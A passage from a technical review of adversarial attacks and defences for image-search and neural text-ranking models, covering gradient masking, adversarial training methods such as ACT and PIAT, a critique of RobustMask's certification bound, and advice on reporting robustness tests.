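Xiao and colleagues' original tests used 20 to 40 attack steps without restarts. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, they reported an accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. Plots showed that this happened because the loss stayed roughly constant and then jumped, even within a 0.1% change to the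 input, so each gradient was valid only in a tiny region.

The attack then averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for adversarial training without the defence, on the same dataset and at almost the same perturbation limit, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

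Their printed formula averages the gradients at the noisy images, although they had proposed estimating the slope from differences in the loss. In an attack on a ranking, that average is zero, because the gradient of a hard rank is zero at almost every noisy image. Differences in the loss still reveal a jump in rank, which is why the random-noise methods and the query-based Order Attack work with exact ranks.

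Xiao and colleagues also tried a transfer attack from an independently trained copy of the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this test weak because the attack was not adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so the failure of such an attack is no evidence for a claimed accuracy of 50% or less.

### Signs that a test has failed

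Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

The last sign can also appear when nothing masks the gradient. In the extended 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues, one attack perturbs a query photo to push a chosen result down the list while keeping other results in place. On photographs of cars, it moved the result 10.0% of the way down the list at a limit of 2/255, but only 3.8% at 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one, so the model can't be more robust at 8/255. Zhou and colleagues explain that the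 larger perturbation triggered the penalty for moving other results, which then dominated the loss.

### Adversarial training for image search

Adversarial training is the main defence that doesn't depend on hiding gradients. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the attacked inputs. Image-search models often learn from triplets of a query $q$, a matching image $p$ and a non-matching image $n$, with the loss

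$$\max\big(0,\;\beta+d(q,p)-d(q,n)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $\beta$ is a margin. Zhou and colleagues found that directly adapting the usual method for classifiers made the triplets too hard, and the model collapsed instead of learning.

Their first defence perturbs all three images so that each embedding moves as far as possible from its original position. The direction is arbitrary, so the perturbation may turn a hard triplet into an easy one or push an image towards an unrelated class. Their later defence, anti-collapse triplet (ACT), perturbs only $p$ and $n$ to pull their embeddings together, and trains the model to separate them. If the two embeddings coincide, their distances to the query are equal and the loss is $\beta$, so the triplet can't become too hard.

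The table gives results on product photos with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Recall at 1 is the percentage of queries whose first result is a correct match, and ranks are percentages of the list length.

| Measure | Undefended | Embedding-shift defence | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1, no attack | 62.9 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Recall at 1, under an attack that favours wrong matches | 0.0 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
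| Rank of a raised product, originally about 50 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Rank of a lowered product, originally near 0 | 99.3 | 43.6 | 10.5 |
| Average robustness score | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

ACT made the attacks much weaker but lowered ordinary recall by 15 points. The size of the drop depends heavily on the data. Recall fell from 99.0% to 98.6% on handwritten digits, and from 53.9% to 27.5% on photographs of birds.

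The robustness score averages ten results, each rescaled from 0 to 100. For ACT on product photos, these range from 15 to 91, so the average of 50.8 hides serious weaknesses. The lowest comes from an attack on the item originally ranked first, which stayed in the top four only 15.3% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues include only white-box attacks in the score, arguing that a model that resists these will probably also resist harder black-box attacks. This reasoning fails when a defence masks gradients, as the k-winners-take-all case shows. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in adversarial training of classifiers, so the omission is less serious here, but anyone using the score to compare other defences would also need a gradient-free attack.

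### Adversarial training for text ranking

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes PIAT, a method for defending text rankers against synonym replacements like those in *PRADA*. PIAT combines the usual training loss with a penalty for any difference between the model's ranking of the original documents and its ranking after some of them are attacked. The penalty compares two of the model's own rankings, so it needs no human labels.

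They compare the two rankings with smooth losses on the whole list. One of these, ListMLE, measures how probable the original order is under the attacked scores:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{(j)}}}{\sum_{m\ge j}e^{s_{(m)}}},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the attacked score of the document that originally held position $j$. In the running example, the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 give a loss of 1.18. If an attack raises C's score to 1.5, the loss rises to 1.65, and training teaches the model to give the altered C a lower score.

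The table shows results for the language model BERT on web passages. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, here counting only the top 10. An attack succeeds if it raises a passage by at least one place.

| Training | MRR, no attack | MRR, under attack | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1 |
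| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9 |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3 |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered MRR slightly, as expected, while PIAT raised it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra unlabelled documents. The table may overstate PIAT's protection, because they trained and tested it with the same type of attack. They acknowledge that they have yet to test it against others.

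### Certification by random masking

An attack test gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may do more damage. A certificate gives a lower limit, by proving that no attack within a stated bound can succeed. CertDR provides one for text rankers, but only if the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to cover any replacement words.

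Their method hides a random share of a document's words and scores what remains. It repeats this with 50 to 200 random masks and ranks the document by its average score. A changed word can affect the score only when the mask leaves it visible. If a document has $T$ words, each mask leaves $v$ visible and the attacker changes $R$, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{v}\Big/\binom{T}{v}.$$

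Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the attack can raise the average score by at most $\Delta$. If the document at position K leads the one at position K+1 by more than $\Delta$, no lower document of that length can enter the top K through $R$ changed words. For a passage of 58 words, the average length in the test collection, the required leads are:

| Share of words masked | Words visible | 1 word changed | 3 words changed | 17 words changed |
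|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues report certifying over 20% of candidates in the top 10 against changes to as much as 30% of their content, or about 17 words here. Certifying against that many changes would require a lead of 0.89 even with 90% of words masked. The condition printed in their paper is far easier to meet because it multiplies $\Delta$ by two further factors.

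One factor is the probability of drawing a particular mask, which the average already includes. Counting it twice divides the required lead by about 40 million for 58 words with six visible. The other factor is the average score of the attacked document under masks that leave a changed word visible. This factor belongs in the bound, but the method estimates it without knowing which words an attacker would choose. A strict guarantee requires using its maximum value of 1. The published certification rates are therefore not proven, but the method can give valid certificates with the corrected bound. For example, with 90% masking and a lead of 0.2, it certifies two changed words.

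Masking also made existing attacks less effective, whatever the status of the proof. These are the success rates, in per cent, of attempts to push documents into the top 10 of a BERT ranker by changing at most 5% of their text. (The table in the paper labels them as defence success, but the discussion treats them as attack success.)

| Defence | Keyword stuffing | *PRADA* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 78.6 |
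| Adversarial training on altered text | 57.1 | 31.0 |
| 30% masked | 64.3 | 38.1 |
| 60% masked | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 90% masked | 11.9 | 23.8 |

Masking 60% of words barely reduced ordinary accuracy, with MRR falling from 0.343 to 0.341 on the main collection, compared with 0.319 for CertDR. The accuracy table omits 90% masking, which gave the best protection. Reranking 100 documents takes 5,000 to 20,000 evaluations of the model instead of 100. A stronger test would also attack the average score directly, by averaging the attack's gradient over many random masks.

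### What to report in a robustness test

The failures above suggest that testers should report the hard measure that matters to users, such as the exact rank or NDCG, before and after the attack. They should also report accuracy without any attack, since a defence can gain robustness by making the ranking worse for everyone.

If the attack uses a soft rank, the tester should try several temperatures, chosen to suit the gaps between scores. C trails B by 0.1 and A by 1.1, so a temperature of 0.05 would give a useful gradient for overtaking B, and 0.5 would give one for overtaking A. The tester should also run the attack with a pairwise hinge loss as a baseline, using the same perturbation limit, steps and restarts. If the hinge loss does more damage than the soft rank at every temperature, the soft rank is a poor choice for the test, and a failed soft-rank attack is not evidence of robustness.

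The tester also needs to run a gradient-free attack on the hard measure, with random changes large enough to alter some ranks, and report how many evaluations the attack used. If this attack beats the gradient attacks, something in the model is probably masking the gradient. The natural next step is then to approximate each hard sort or selection with a differentiable function in the backward pass.

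Finally, the tester should combine the attacks by taking the worst result for each input. Suppose a soft-rank attack succeeds on 40 of 100 photos and a gradient-free attack succeeds on 30, with 10 photos in both groups. At least 60 photos appear safe under either attack alone, but only 40 withstand both.
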